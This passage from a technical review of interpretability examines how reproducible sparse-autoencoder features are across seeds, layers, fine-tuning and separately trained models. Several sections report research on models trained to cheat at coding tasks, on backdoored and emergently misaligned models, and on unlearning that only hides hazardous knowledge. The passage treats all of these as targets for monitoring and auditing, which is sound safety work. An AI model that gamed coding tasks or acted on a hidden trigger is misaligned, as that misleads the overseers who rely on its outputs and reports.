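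In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. The random models may have scored well because a random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time, and individual words are already sparse in ordinary text. A dictionary could therefore recover a feature for the word "tank" from an untrained network.

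In the random models, a feature at any depth usually responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as abstract features should. An average interpretability score does not show this difference.

Agreement between seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their fits on a randomly initialised GPT-2, feature descriptions could still score well, but the share of features that reliably reappeared fell sharply. The agreement they found on the trained GPT-2 therefore doesn't come from the fitting method alone.

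### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k dictionaries, each with 16,384 entries, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to measure how often each feature reappears. For each feature in one dictionary, they recorded the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if that share was at least 95%, and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

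Removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because an average unstable feature was active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for a stable one. The ratio slightly overcorrects for this difference, since four times 0.18% is 0.72%.

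Stable and unstable features also differed in content. Descriptions of unstable features often concerned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable features included ones for phrases such as "so as to" and for broader groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

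This is reassuring for most uses of a dictionary. As with the deleted neurons earlier, though, an average over ordinary text could hide a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

Stability also depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. The table gives results for the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry, and hierarchical top-k trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

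| Method | Active entries per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The L1 dictionaries were the most stable but described the states least well. Among the top-k dictionaries, those that reconstructed the states better were also less stable. JumpReLU with 93 active entries was an exception. It explained as much variance as top-k with 80 but had a third as many unstable features, so at least some of the instability must come from the fitting method rather than from the model. More training doesn't remove the instability. In the main top-k setting, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion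 tokens.

### The same plane with different axes

Two fits can have no directions in common and still cover the same part of the space. Suppose one uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Either pair can rebuild every state in the plane, if we ignore the rule that an autoencoder's amounts can't be negative. The best one-to-one pairing between the fits has two cosines of 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.7 they share no features.

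Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability in real dictionaries is of this kind. In each fit, the unstable directions occupied a smaller part of the space than an equal number of stable ones. A subspace computed from the unstable features of one fit also approximated those of other fits well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

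The shared part of the space is fairly large, however. By the researchers' measure, the unstable directions spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of the squared length of an average direction, so two subspaces of that size would overlap substantially by chance. The classifier is more convincing evidence because it distinguishes unstable directions from the other features in the same dictionary.

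They also built an artificial data set to check that the mechanism could work. It had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Top-k dictionaries fitted with different seeds recovered the unrestricted features almost every time, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The subspace they learned for the features in the plane was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

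The experiment shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to make them unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues accept that instability in practice may have other causes too. It doesn't show that the axes within the plane are arbitrary, because the 20 features were real and the dictionaries failed to find them. In a further test, the researchers recovered the 20 directions better by clustering what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, so the data did contain the information. This isn't yet a practical method, because they needed to know how many directions to look for.

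*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also suggests that groups are more reproducible than single entries. It fits dictionaries to the rows of Qwen3.5-2B's unembedding and examines which tokens they associate with each side of a contrast such as bug versus insect. A third fit recovered about 75% of the tokens on which the first two fits agreed, compared with 1.4% for unrelated contrasts. The 75% somewhat overstates reproducibility because the test leaves out tokens on which the first two fits disagreed.

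### Predicting stability from a single fit

Training dozens of dictionaries to find the reliable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to use a single dictionary to predict which features are reliable. They trained top-k dictionaries with 8,192 entries on the middle layer of Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each value of k. They called a feature stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in the dictionaries from both other seeds.

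After 1 billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. About 69% of the entries in the k = 256 dictionaries never activated. Excluding them raised the stable share to only about 16%, and adjusting the threshold didn't bring it up to the level of the smaller k values either. The number of dimensions may matter. The first uniqueness condition described earlier generally needs at least 2k dimensions, and Pythia-70m has 512, which is the minimum for k = 256 and leaves no margin for noise.

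To predict which features are stable, Lim and colleagues computed six simple statistics for each feature, such as how often it activates and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. At k = 64, a classifier using all six ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone and 50% by guessing.

The best single predictor of a feature's stability across fits was crowding, the average cosine between the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded features were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to place the directions.

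Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded features looked stable only because some other direction was always close enough to pass the threshold. They compared when the matched features were active. A stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation with the feature. So the matches were the same features, rather than arbitrary directions from a shared subspace. This doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, whose explanation concerns the features that fail to match.

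When fitted on Pythia-70m and tested on other models, the classifier scored 85% on Pythia-160m, nearly as high as one fitted on that model, and 77% on GPT-2 small after the statistics were rescaled for it. A developer could use the classifier to decide which features to label first. But all three fits for each k used the data in the same order, as did the fits by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Agreement might be lower if the order also changed.

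### Dictionaries of different sizes

Perfect agreement between seeds would show only that a dictionary of a given size is unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* also requires a canonical set of features to be complete and indivisible. To test completeness, the researchers added entries from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries to one of 768, one at a time. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

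In the larger dictionary, 657 entries had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Such entries tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. A larger dictionary can always be trained, and nobody knows what size is large enough.

The evidence that features can be divided is less conclusive. When the researchers broke a large dictionary's entries into simpler ones, an "Einstein" feature split into parts such as scientist, Germany and famous person. But the simpler entries explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the decomposition missed much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

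Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that these differences are compatible with a single true dictionary. Under assumptions like those of the earlier uniqueness theorems, they prove that any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every state must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once as the true one. Under further conditions, they also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will approximately recover the most common ones. Two dictionaries of different sizes would then differ because the larger one also recovers less common features.

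Tests of the theory's predictions used two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger size tested, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries fitted to different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes, as others had reported, but came back in the largest dictionaries.

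The returning features are the most interesting result because simple splitting gives no reason to expect them. But the proofs require exact sparse sums, and the fact that 70% of the features persist doesn't show that the other 30% belong to the same list. The residual stream of a model that generates text might also behave differently from a single vector that represents a whole document.

### Making fits agree

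If dictionaries are unstable because they are poorly fitted, better methods should make them more stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think researchers have been too pessimistic. On artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, a top-k dictionary with the correct size and k had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. Top-k dictionaries for a real language model reached an average of 0.80 between seeds. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features above a threshold.

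The result on artificial data makes the ranking on real models harder to interpret. L1 dictionaries agree with one another more than top-k dictionaries do on GPT-2, but on artificial data, where the true features are known, the top-k dictionary was much closer to them. Fits can agree because they all make the same mistake. For example, the sparsity penalty pushes fits toward combined entries such as "red triangle" whatever the seed.

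*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. To reduce computation, it averages 32,000 cluster centres of the data instead of the individual activations. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from its average.

On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds rose from 0.54 for a top-k dictionary to 0.93 for the relaxed version, with almost no loss of explained variance. The relaxed version also recovered known objects from collages of images more accurately, at 94% compared with 81%.

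But some of that agreement may be built in. The published code starts the averages at the cluster centres, so if every run uses the same centres, every run also starts from the same dictionary. Changing the seed was largely meant to prevent this. The method is also unproven on language; Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

They pooled the features of several fits, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary top-k dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. But some of its features became less reproducible during that training, so the less stable directions apparently help with reconstruction.

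### What would settle it

GPT-2's states seem to favour particular directions, since half the features return in at least 95% of fits and features return less reliably in a random GPT-2. This is evidence against the idea that a model has no true dictionary at all. It is still plausible that some features are definite and the rest of the state has no preferred division.

Poor fitting clearly explains part of the disagreement, since JumpReLU had far fewer unstable features than top-k at the same explained variance. Poor fitting would explain nearly all of the disagreement if agreement approached 100% as reconstruction error approached zero, across different seeds, data orders and dictionary sizes. The plateau at 8% is evidence against this, but only for one method at one size and one value of k.

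To test the explanation based on shared subspaces, researchers could take a subspace in which the fits disagree, randomly rotate the unstable directions within it, and refit only the amounts. If the rotated dictionary were just as sparse and accurate, and removing its features had equally specific effects on the model, the choice of axes would be arbitrary. If one orientation consistently did better, the model would have real axes there that current methods miss. The random rotation of the J-lens vectors was a similar test, and the model's attention heads favoured the original directions. If even the subspaces failed to recur once the fitting improved, that part of the state would have no common dictionary.

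## Whether a basis holds across layers, training and fine-tuning

Repeated fits to one layer of a finished model can show whether a method gives consistent results. Developers also want to read several layers, and they often keep training a model after someone has labelled its directions. A direction labelled at layer 15 would be far more useful if it meant the same thing at layer 25, or after the model was fine-tuned into an assistant.

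Researchers disagree about how much the meaning of a representation changes across layers. Shone and Dunlap list four papers, including the tuned-lens paper by Belrose and colleagues, in which representations appear to change from layer to layer. But in Shone and Dunlap's own tests, a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

### The evidence for drift

The tuned lens outperforms the logit lens by using a separate matrix for each layer, but this does not by itself show that the coordinates change between layers. The matrices are trained to predict the model's output, so they also have to approximate what the later layers usually add. A middle layer could use exactly the same directions as the final layer and still need a matrix if it represents "spider" and later layers compute "eight".

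*Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) followed the directions of 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, through the layers of 26 models. A concept's direction turns as the concept forms and then settles. Henry removed each concept either at the layer where it separates most cleanly from its opposite or slightly later, where its direction has stopped turning. The later removal did more damage in 304 of 442 cases (69%). In GPT-2 XL, removing negation left 59% of the original separation when done at the earlier layer and 31% at the later one.

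That fits the idea that the direction is still forming at the first layer. But a later edit also leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept, which may explain some of the extra damage. The later edit did more damage in 74% of cases among models with ordinary attention, but only 44% among Gemma models.

Another way to test this is to train a single sparse autoencoder on the states of every layer at once. On any one token, each of its entries tends to be active at a single layer, although entries spread over more layers in larger models. Translating the states with tuned-lens matrices first doesn't clearly increase the sharing of entries across layers, though it should if mismatched coordinates were the main obstacle. The layers may instead contain different features.

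### Moving a neuron's output

Shone and Dunlap tested more directly whether layers share the same coordinates by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Suppose a neuron at layer 10 outputs the vector (1, 0), which promotes "spider" there, but layer 20's coordinates are rotated by a quarter turn, so that "spider" is (0, 1). Adding the neuron's output at layer 20 should then promote something other than "spider". If an output still promotes the same word after being moved, its direction has the same meaning at both layers.

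The outputs mostly kept their meaning, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis across most layers. This conclusion covers only what neurons write, so a neuron's input vector, a dictionary entry's encoder or a trained classifier might still need changing at another layer.

The architecture makes the result plausible, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and nothing rotates it between layers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that the activations of individual stream coordinates are strongly continuous from one layer to the next, even as the activations grow denser.

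A state can nevertheless turn a long way without losing anything. Take a state with length 10, and let each of the next ten layers add 3 units at right angles to everything already there. The final length is √(100 + 90), or about 13.8, and the state has turned by about 44 degrees. The original 10 units are all still present. (A real layer can also remove a direction by writing its opposite, so nothing guarantees that a feature will persist.)

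### How a direction can stay while its feature turns

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the vector a layer writes from what tends to accompany it later. Suppose a layer writes "spider" as (1, 0, 0), and a later MLP responds by adding (0, 1, 0) for "eight legs". The state on texts about spiders then differs from the state on other texts by (1, 1, 0).

If directions are learned from the states, the spider feature will appear to have turned by 45 degrees. The old reading vector, (1, 0, 0), still returns 1, so a detector from the earlier layer would keep working. A dictionary entry from that layer would do much worse, because it can rebuild only half of the shift's squared length.

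The same separation appears in the J-lens. For a nudge and an output at the same token position, the Jacobian is

J = I + average response of the later layers

where I is the identity matrix. The identity is the nudge itself, which the stream carries to the end unchanged. The second term is whatever the later layers add or remove because of the nudge. Near the end of the model few layers remain to respond, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J approaches the identity there. This is why the logit lens works well in late layers.

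Later layers can change a direction's effect even if they preserve the direction itself. In two dimensions, let (1, 0) be the output row for "spider" and (0, 1) the row for "legs". Suppose a layer adds (0, 2) when it receives (1, 0). If we write (1, 0) before that layer, the final state moves by (1, 2), and the J-lens ranks "legs" above "spider". If we write it after that layer, the final state moves by only (1, 0), and "spider" ranks first. Shone and Dunlap's result implies that such large changes in meaning are uncommon for neurons, at least across most layers.

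### Where the layers change

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the J-lens vectors of different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, one centres each layer's vectors and makes a table of the dot products between every pair. CKA is the cosine similarity between two layers' tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect CKA.

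The layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 formed an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a small late one. No rotation could remove those boundaries, because the relations among the vectors change there. The researchers caution that some models have more gradual transitions, and that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

Two layers whose representations differ only by a 90-degree rotation would still have a CKA of 1, so high CKA inside the middle block doesn't show that its layers share directions. Moving a vector from one layer to another is therefore the more informative test for grounding.

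Elie, in *J-space, open models*, found the same three blocks in Qwen3-1.7B. Two separate fits of the lens to one model had a CKA of about 0.997, so fitting noise can't explain the blocks. Elie calls the work "vibe coded" because an AI model ran most of it with little supervision, so the results need to be replicated.

Across six models, Elie found that the effect of a nudge on the output at later positions dropped suddenly about 60–70% of the way through the layers. In the two models tested on texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect dropped by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 at every distance from 2 to 4,095 tokens. A steering vector moved past that point could therefore keep its label but lose more than half of its influence on the rest of the text.

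### One dictionary for several layers

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers together and rebuilds all of them from one shared code. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, one of the papers that Shone and Dunlap list as evidence of drift. For a token whose state at layer l is x(l), it computes

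fᵢ = ReLU(sum over layers of eᵢ(l) · x(l) + cᵢ)

x̂(l) = b(l) + f₁v₁(l) + f₂v₂(l) + …

and training minimises

sum over layers of |x(l) − x̂(l)|² + λ × sum over entries of fᵢ × (sum over layers of |vᵢ(l)|)

Each entry has a single amount per token but a separate direction at each layer. In the spider example, one entry could have the direction (1, 0, 0) at the earlier layer and (1, 1, 0) at the later one. The length of an entry's direction shows whether the feature is present at that layer, with a length of zero meaning it is absent. The angle between an entry's directions at two layers shows how far the feature has turned.

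Each feature in the dictionary then needs only one label for both layers, whereas two ordinary autoencoders would produce two unrelated lists of features. This assumes that a feature's strengths at different layers stay in a fixed ratio. If the "spider" feature fades by layer 20 in some texts but not in others, a single amount can't describe its strength at both layers.

### Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

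The same method works on two models. We run a base model and its chat version on the same text, and treat their states at matching layers as the two layers of a crosscoder. The relative length of an entry's directions,

|v_chat| / (|v_base| + |v_chat|)

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models represent equally strongly, near 1 for one that only the chat model has, and near 0 for one that only the base model has. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found that most features were shared.

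The few that looked exclusive are harder to interpret, because the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways. The first is by shrinking a weak direction to zero. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's state but only 0.08 to the base model's. With the amount set to 1, the best chat direction has a length of 0.9. Any base direction with a length above zero increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so training sets that length to zero. The relative length is then 1, although the base model has the feature.

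In the second, training splits a shared feature into two entries. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to each model. Ignoring shrinkage, the penalty is λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ for one shared entry and λ + λ = 2λ for two entries, one for each model. Because the penalty is the same either way, training can produce a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature that are active on the same tokens.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified both problems. They badly affected the standard crosscoder in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A version of the top-k rule helped considerably, as expected, because a split feature uses two of the available places and a shared one uses only one. Several of the features that still looked specific to the chat model were for refusing requests. Fine-tuning therefore seems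 to add features, but a list from the standard crosscoder will exaggerate how many.

An ordinary dictionary trained on a base model often works on a model fine-tuned from it without any of this, but not always. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) applied dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions. The dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' states well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B.

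Good reconstruction isn't enough for monitoring either. Sharkey and colleagues reported that dictionaries fitted on general text mostly lacked an entry for refusing a harmful request. A missing entry like that may hardly affect the average reconstruction error.

### What post-training puts into the J-space

Post-training also changes which vocabulary directions are active on the same text. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user mentions taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and then says the pain is gone. At the word "is", the base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model's readout contained "safe" for 1,000 mg and "dangerous" for 8,000 mg, well before its turn to answer. Both models went on to give similar responses, so the assistant's assessment had moved earlier, into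 the user's message.

The largest measured difference came from a test in which the models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. Both models copied the text perfectly, but the concept nearly always reached the top five tokens of the readout. The table shows how often two other kinds of word reached the top five, across 40 concepts.

| Word in the readout | Base model | Post-trained model |
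|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither kind of word appeared when the models were asked to think *about* the concept. The researchers tentatively read this as the model registering its own failure, though the instruction alone might produce the words. On the same task, a monitor that triggers on "fail" would go off more than five times as often after post-training, even if the direction for "fail" hadn't moved.

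The comparison doesn't show how far the directions moved, because it measures which words are active, and a word could become more active along an unchanged direction.

Training that teaches unwanted behaviour can also leave traces in a model's readout. The researchers compared four versions of a model from an experiment on cheating at coding tasks: a clean baseline, a version trained on documents describing the cheats, one then trained on coding with reinforcement learning, and one that had also had safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were essentially absent from the baseline's readout. They were common after training on the documents, more common after reinforcement learning, and only partly reduced by safety training. The versions could be compared directly because the readout used the same vocabulary at every stage. With a dictionary refitted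 from scratch at each stage, the researchers would have had to match its entries first.

Another experiment tested whether newly trained behaviour uses these directions. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved on uninterrupted tasks, where words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the readout. Removing the directions for those words largely reversed the improvement, so the fine-tuning apparently worked through directions that people could already name.

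### Neurons after fine-tuning

Neurons are easier to track through fine-tuning than dictionary entries. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and doesn't reorder them, so neuron 300 in the new model comes from neuron 300 in the old one. Researchers can see any change in the neuron's vectors by comparing the weights directly, without searching for a match or fitting a rotation.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models built to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off bad behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs don't mention it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. They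 also used the comparison to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights.

A changed neuron's label from the base model is therefore a sensible first guess about its behaviour after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can change what activates a neuron without changing what it promotes. For example, a neuron that promotes insults may still do so but also respond to a trigger phrase that didn't activate it before. Its output label would still be correct, but its input label would be missing the trigger phrase.

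Unlearning methods are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity questions, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods that generalised best seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A developer who relied only on the model's wrong answers might delete the labels for those facts even though the neurons that recall them could still be working.

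### Features during pretraining

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, because it starts from random weights. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to follow features through checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia models. Most features began to form around one particular point in training, so before then a label has little to refer to. More complex features appeared later.

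A neuron's function can be recognisable before it has settled. The neuron that Cammarata followed from "iy" to "do it yourself" had a recognisable function early on but kept acquiring new ones.

Some movement continues much later in training, and there is no single step at which every feature stops moving. In the GPT2-small models that Nandan and colleagues trained, more than 80% of universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Small losses accumulate, though. If exactly 80% stayed universal over each interval, independently and without any returning, 33% would be left after five intervals.

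### When to keep, correct or refit

When a feature's direction rotates by an angle θ, the effect depends on how the old direction is used. A detector that takes a dot product with the old direction keeps cos θ of the feature's signal. A dictionary entry for the old direction leaves sin²θ of the feature's squared length unreconstructed, unless other entries cover the difference.

| Turn | Signal left for a detector | Share an old entry can't rebuild |
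|---|---|---|
| 10° | 98% | 3% |
| 25° | 91% | 18% |
| 45° | 71% | 50% |
| 60° | 50% | 75% |

If every feature turned by 10 degrees, a dictionary's explained variance would fall from 89% to about 86%, a drop comparable to the differences between fitting methods on GPT-2. At 45 degrees, it would fall to about 45%. A reasonable rule is to keep the old directions for turns of up to about 10 degrees and try a correction for larger ones. A detector can still work after a turn of about 25 degrees if its threshold is reset and other features haven't turned toward its direction.

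To correct for the change, one fits a rotation or another linear map between the old and new versions' states on the same texts. The map should then be tested on texts left out of the fit. If explained variance returns to within a few percentage points of a fresh dictionary's, the old labels are worth keeping. If it doesn't, the new states probably contain something that the old directions can't represent, and the dictionary needs refitting.

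For a fine-tuned version of a labelled model, the evidence supports keeping the neuron labels and testing the old dictionary before training a new one. Thresholds need resetting either way, because "fail" rose from 17% to 93%. At another layer, neurons' output labels should mostly still hold, but a dictionary usually needs refitting, especially if the move crosses the block boundaries at about 38% and 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. A lens needs its own matrix at each layer, but recomputing that matrix takes no new labels.

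None of these averages would reveal one missing feature. Before relying on an old dictionary for a chat model, a developer should run it on requests that the model refuses and check whether any entry responds to the refusal. If none does, the dictionary needs new entries, even if it reconstructs the rest of the state well.

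## Whether separately trained models share a basis up to a rotation

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so many of the old labels probably still apply. When two models are trained separately from scratch, neither starts from the other's weights. Labels would be easiest to move between them if one were a rotated copy of the other, as described earlier, because a single matrix would then map every direction to its counterpart.

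A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if two models' representations differ only by a rotation, the similarity between any two texts must be exactly the same in both models. Researchers can check this before they fit a map between the models.

### Comparing models without shared coordinates

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), used earlier to compare the layers of one model, can also compare two models of different widths, because its tables of dot products then have one row per text instead of one per coordinate. Suppose four texts have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A. If model B's states are a rotation of these, the CKA is 1. Suppose instead that model B stretches the second axis to twice its length. The dot product of the two tables is then 20 and their lengths are 2.83 and 8.25. The CKA, which is the cosine similarity of the tables, falls to 0.86, and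 no rotation of B can raise it.

Moschella and colleagues (2023) used relative representations, which describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of anchor inputs instead of by its coordinates in the model's own basis. Suppose two anchor texts have the states (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in one model. A third text with the state (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 1 to them, so its relative coordinates are (0.6, 1). If a second model has the same states rotated by a quarter turn, the anchors are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), the third text's state is (−4, 3), and its relative coordinates are still (0.6, 1). A detector built on those two numbers would work in both models without a fitted rotation, but only if both have processed the same anchor texts.

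Stretching the second axis by a factor of two changes the relative coordinates to (0.35, 1), so this method also depends on the models having nearly the same geometry. It is better for reading representations than for editing them, because editing requires converting the list of similarities back into a vector that can be added to the residual stream.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more similar, even though the vision models process only images and the language models only text.

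One test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, one finds the ten images nearest to its image according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to the language model, then counts how many pairs are on both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". Working with text alone, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings, which are single vectors for whole texts, from one model's space to another's without any paired examples. This would be impossible if the two sets of vectors had unrelated shapes. The method also creates a security risk, because someone who steals only the vectors can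 use it to extract sensitive information about the documents.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used paired sentences to map an English model's vectors to those of a separately trained French model. On 1,173 test sentences, the nearest French sentence was the right translation 88.7% of the time after a single rotation, compared with 0.2% with no map. More flexible maps brought the English vectors closer to the French ones on average but matched fewer sentences to the right translation.

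### The case that the likeness is shallow

Two unrelated models don't have a CKA of zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that if one shuffles the texts of one model, the average CKA is

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of texts and D is each model's participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions its states use. With 1,024 texts, models that use 100 dimensions score about 0.10 by chance and models that use 500 score about 0.49. A trend towards higher scores in larger models could therefore come from their width.

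In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this, and for deeper models having more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They shuffled the texts many times, searched again for the best pair of layers each time, and found a threshold c that chance scores rarely exceed. The calibrated score is (score − c) / (1 − c), or zero if that is negative.

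Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

The correction may itself remove a real trend. If a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, which reverses the trend. Shi and colleagues show that this can happen when the layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold for all the others. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance and followed the original preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its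 sign. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the identity of related items from the distances between them. Agreement about which items are related grew with model size, even when they measured it with a tree that links the whole data set. The trend flattened as they required closer agreement on distance. (The tree adds less than it seems to, since Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links simply join an item to its nearest neighbour.)

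However, their strict settings give almost no weight to links with even small mismatches in distance. A shared link gets the weight exp(−|log ratio of the two distances| / τ), so a 10% mismatch has a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. A flat trend at τ = 0.01 shows that the models don't agree to within about a percent, but the distances could still be close enough for a rotation to be useful.

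Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 items are too few. In a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. When they searched among 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable only when the neighbour lists grew in proportion to the data, so the two models agreed on broad categories but not on fine detail. The trend with language ability also levelled off for recent models on reasoning benchmarks.

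Shi and colleagues point out that part of that fall comes from the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. But agreement between models of the same kind fell far less on the same enlarged data. Six language models from different families, given captions of images in the same category, produced almost the same ranking of distances between captions, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

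That last result matters more for moving labels between language models than the dispute about images does. It is strong evidence of a shared arrangement, though the ranks of distances can match even if one model stretches its large distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that the similarity may partly reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. Labels could still carry over, since they only need the two models' representations to match, but a spurious match might not hold on new kinds of text.

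### Why a rotation, and not some other map

A language model's output depends on its final state only through the unembedding. Ignoring normalisation, one could stretch the state along some direction, shrink the matching part of the unembedding, and get the same scores. Good predictions therefore don't explain why two models should have the same distances between states.

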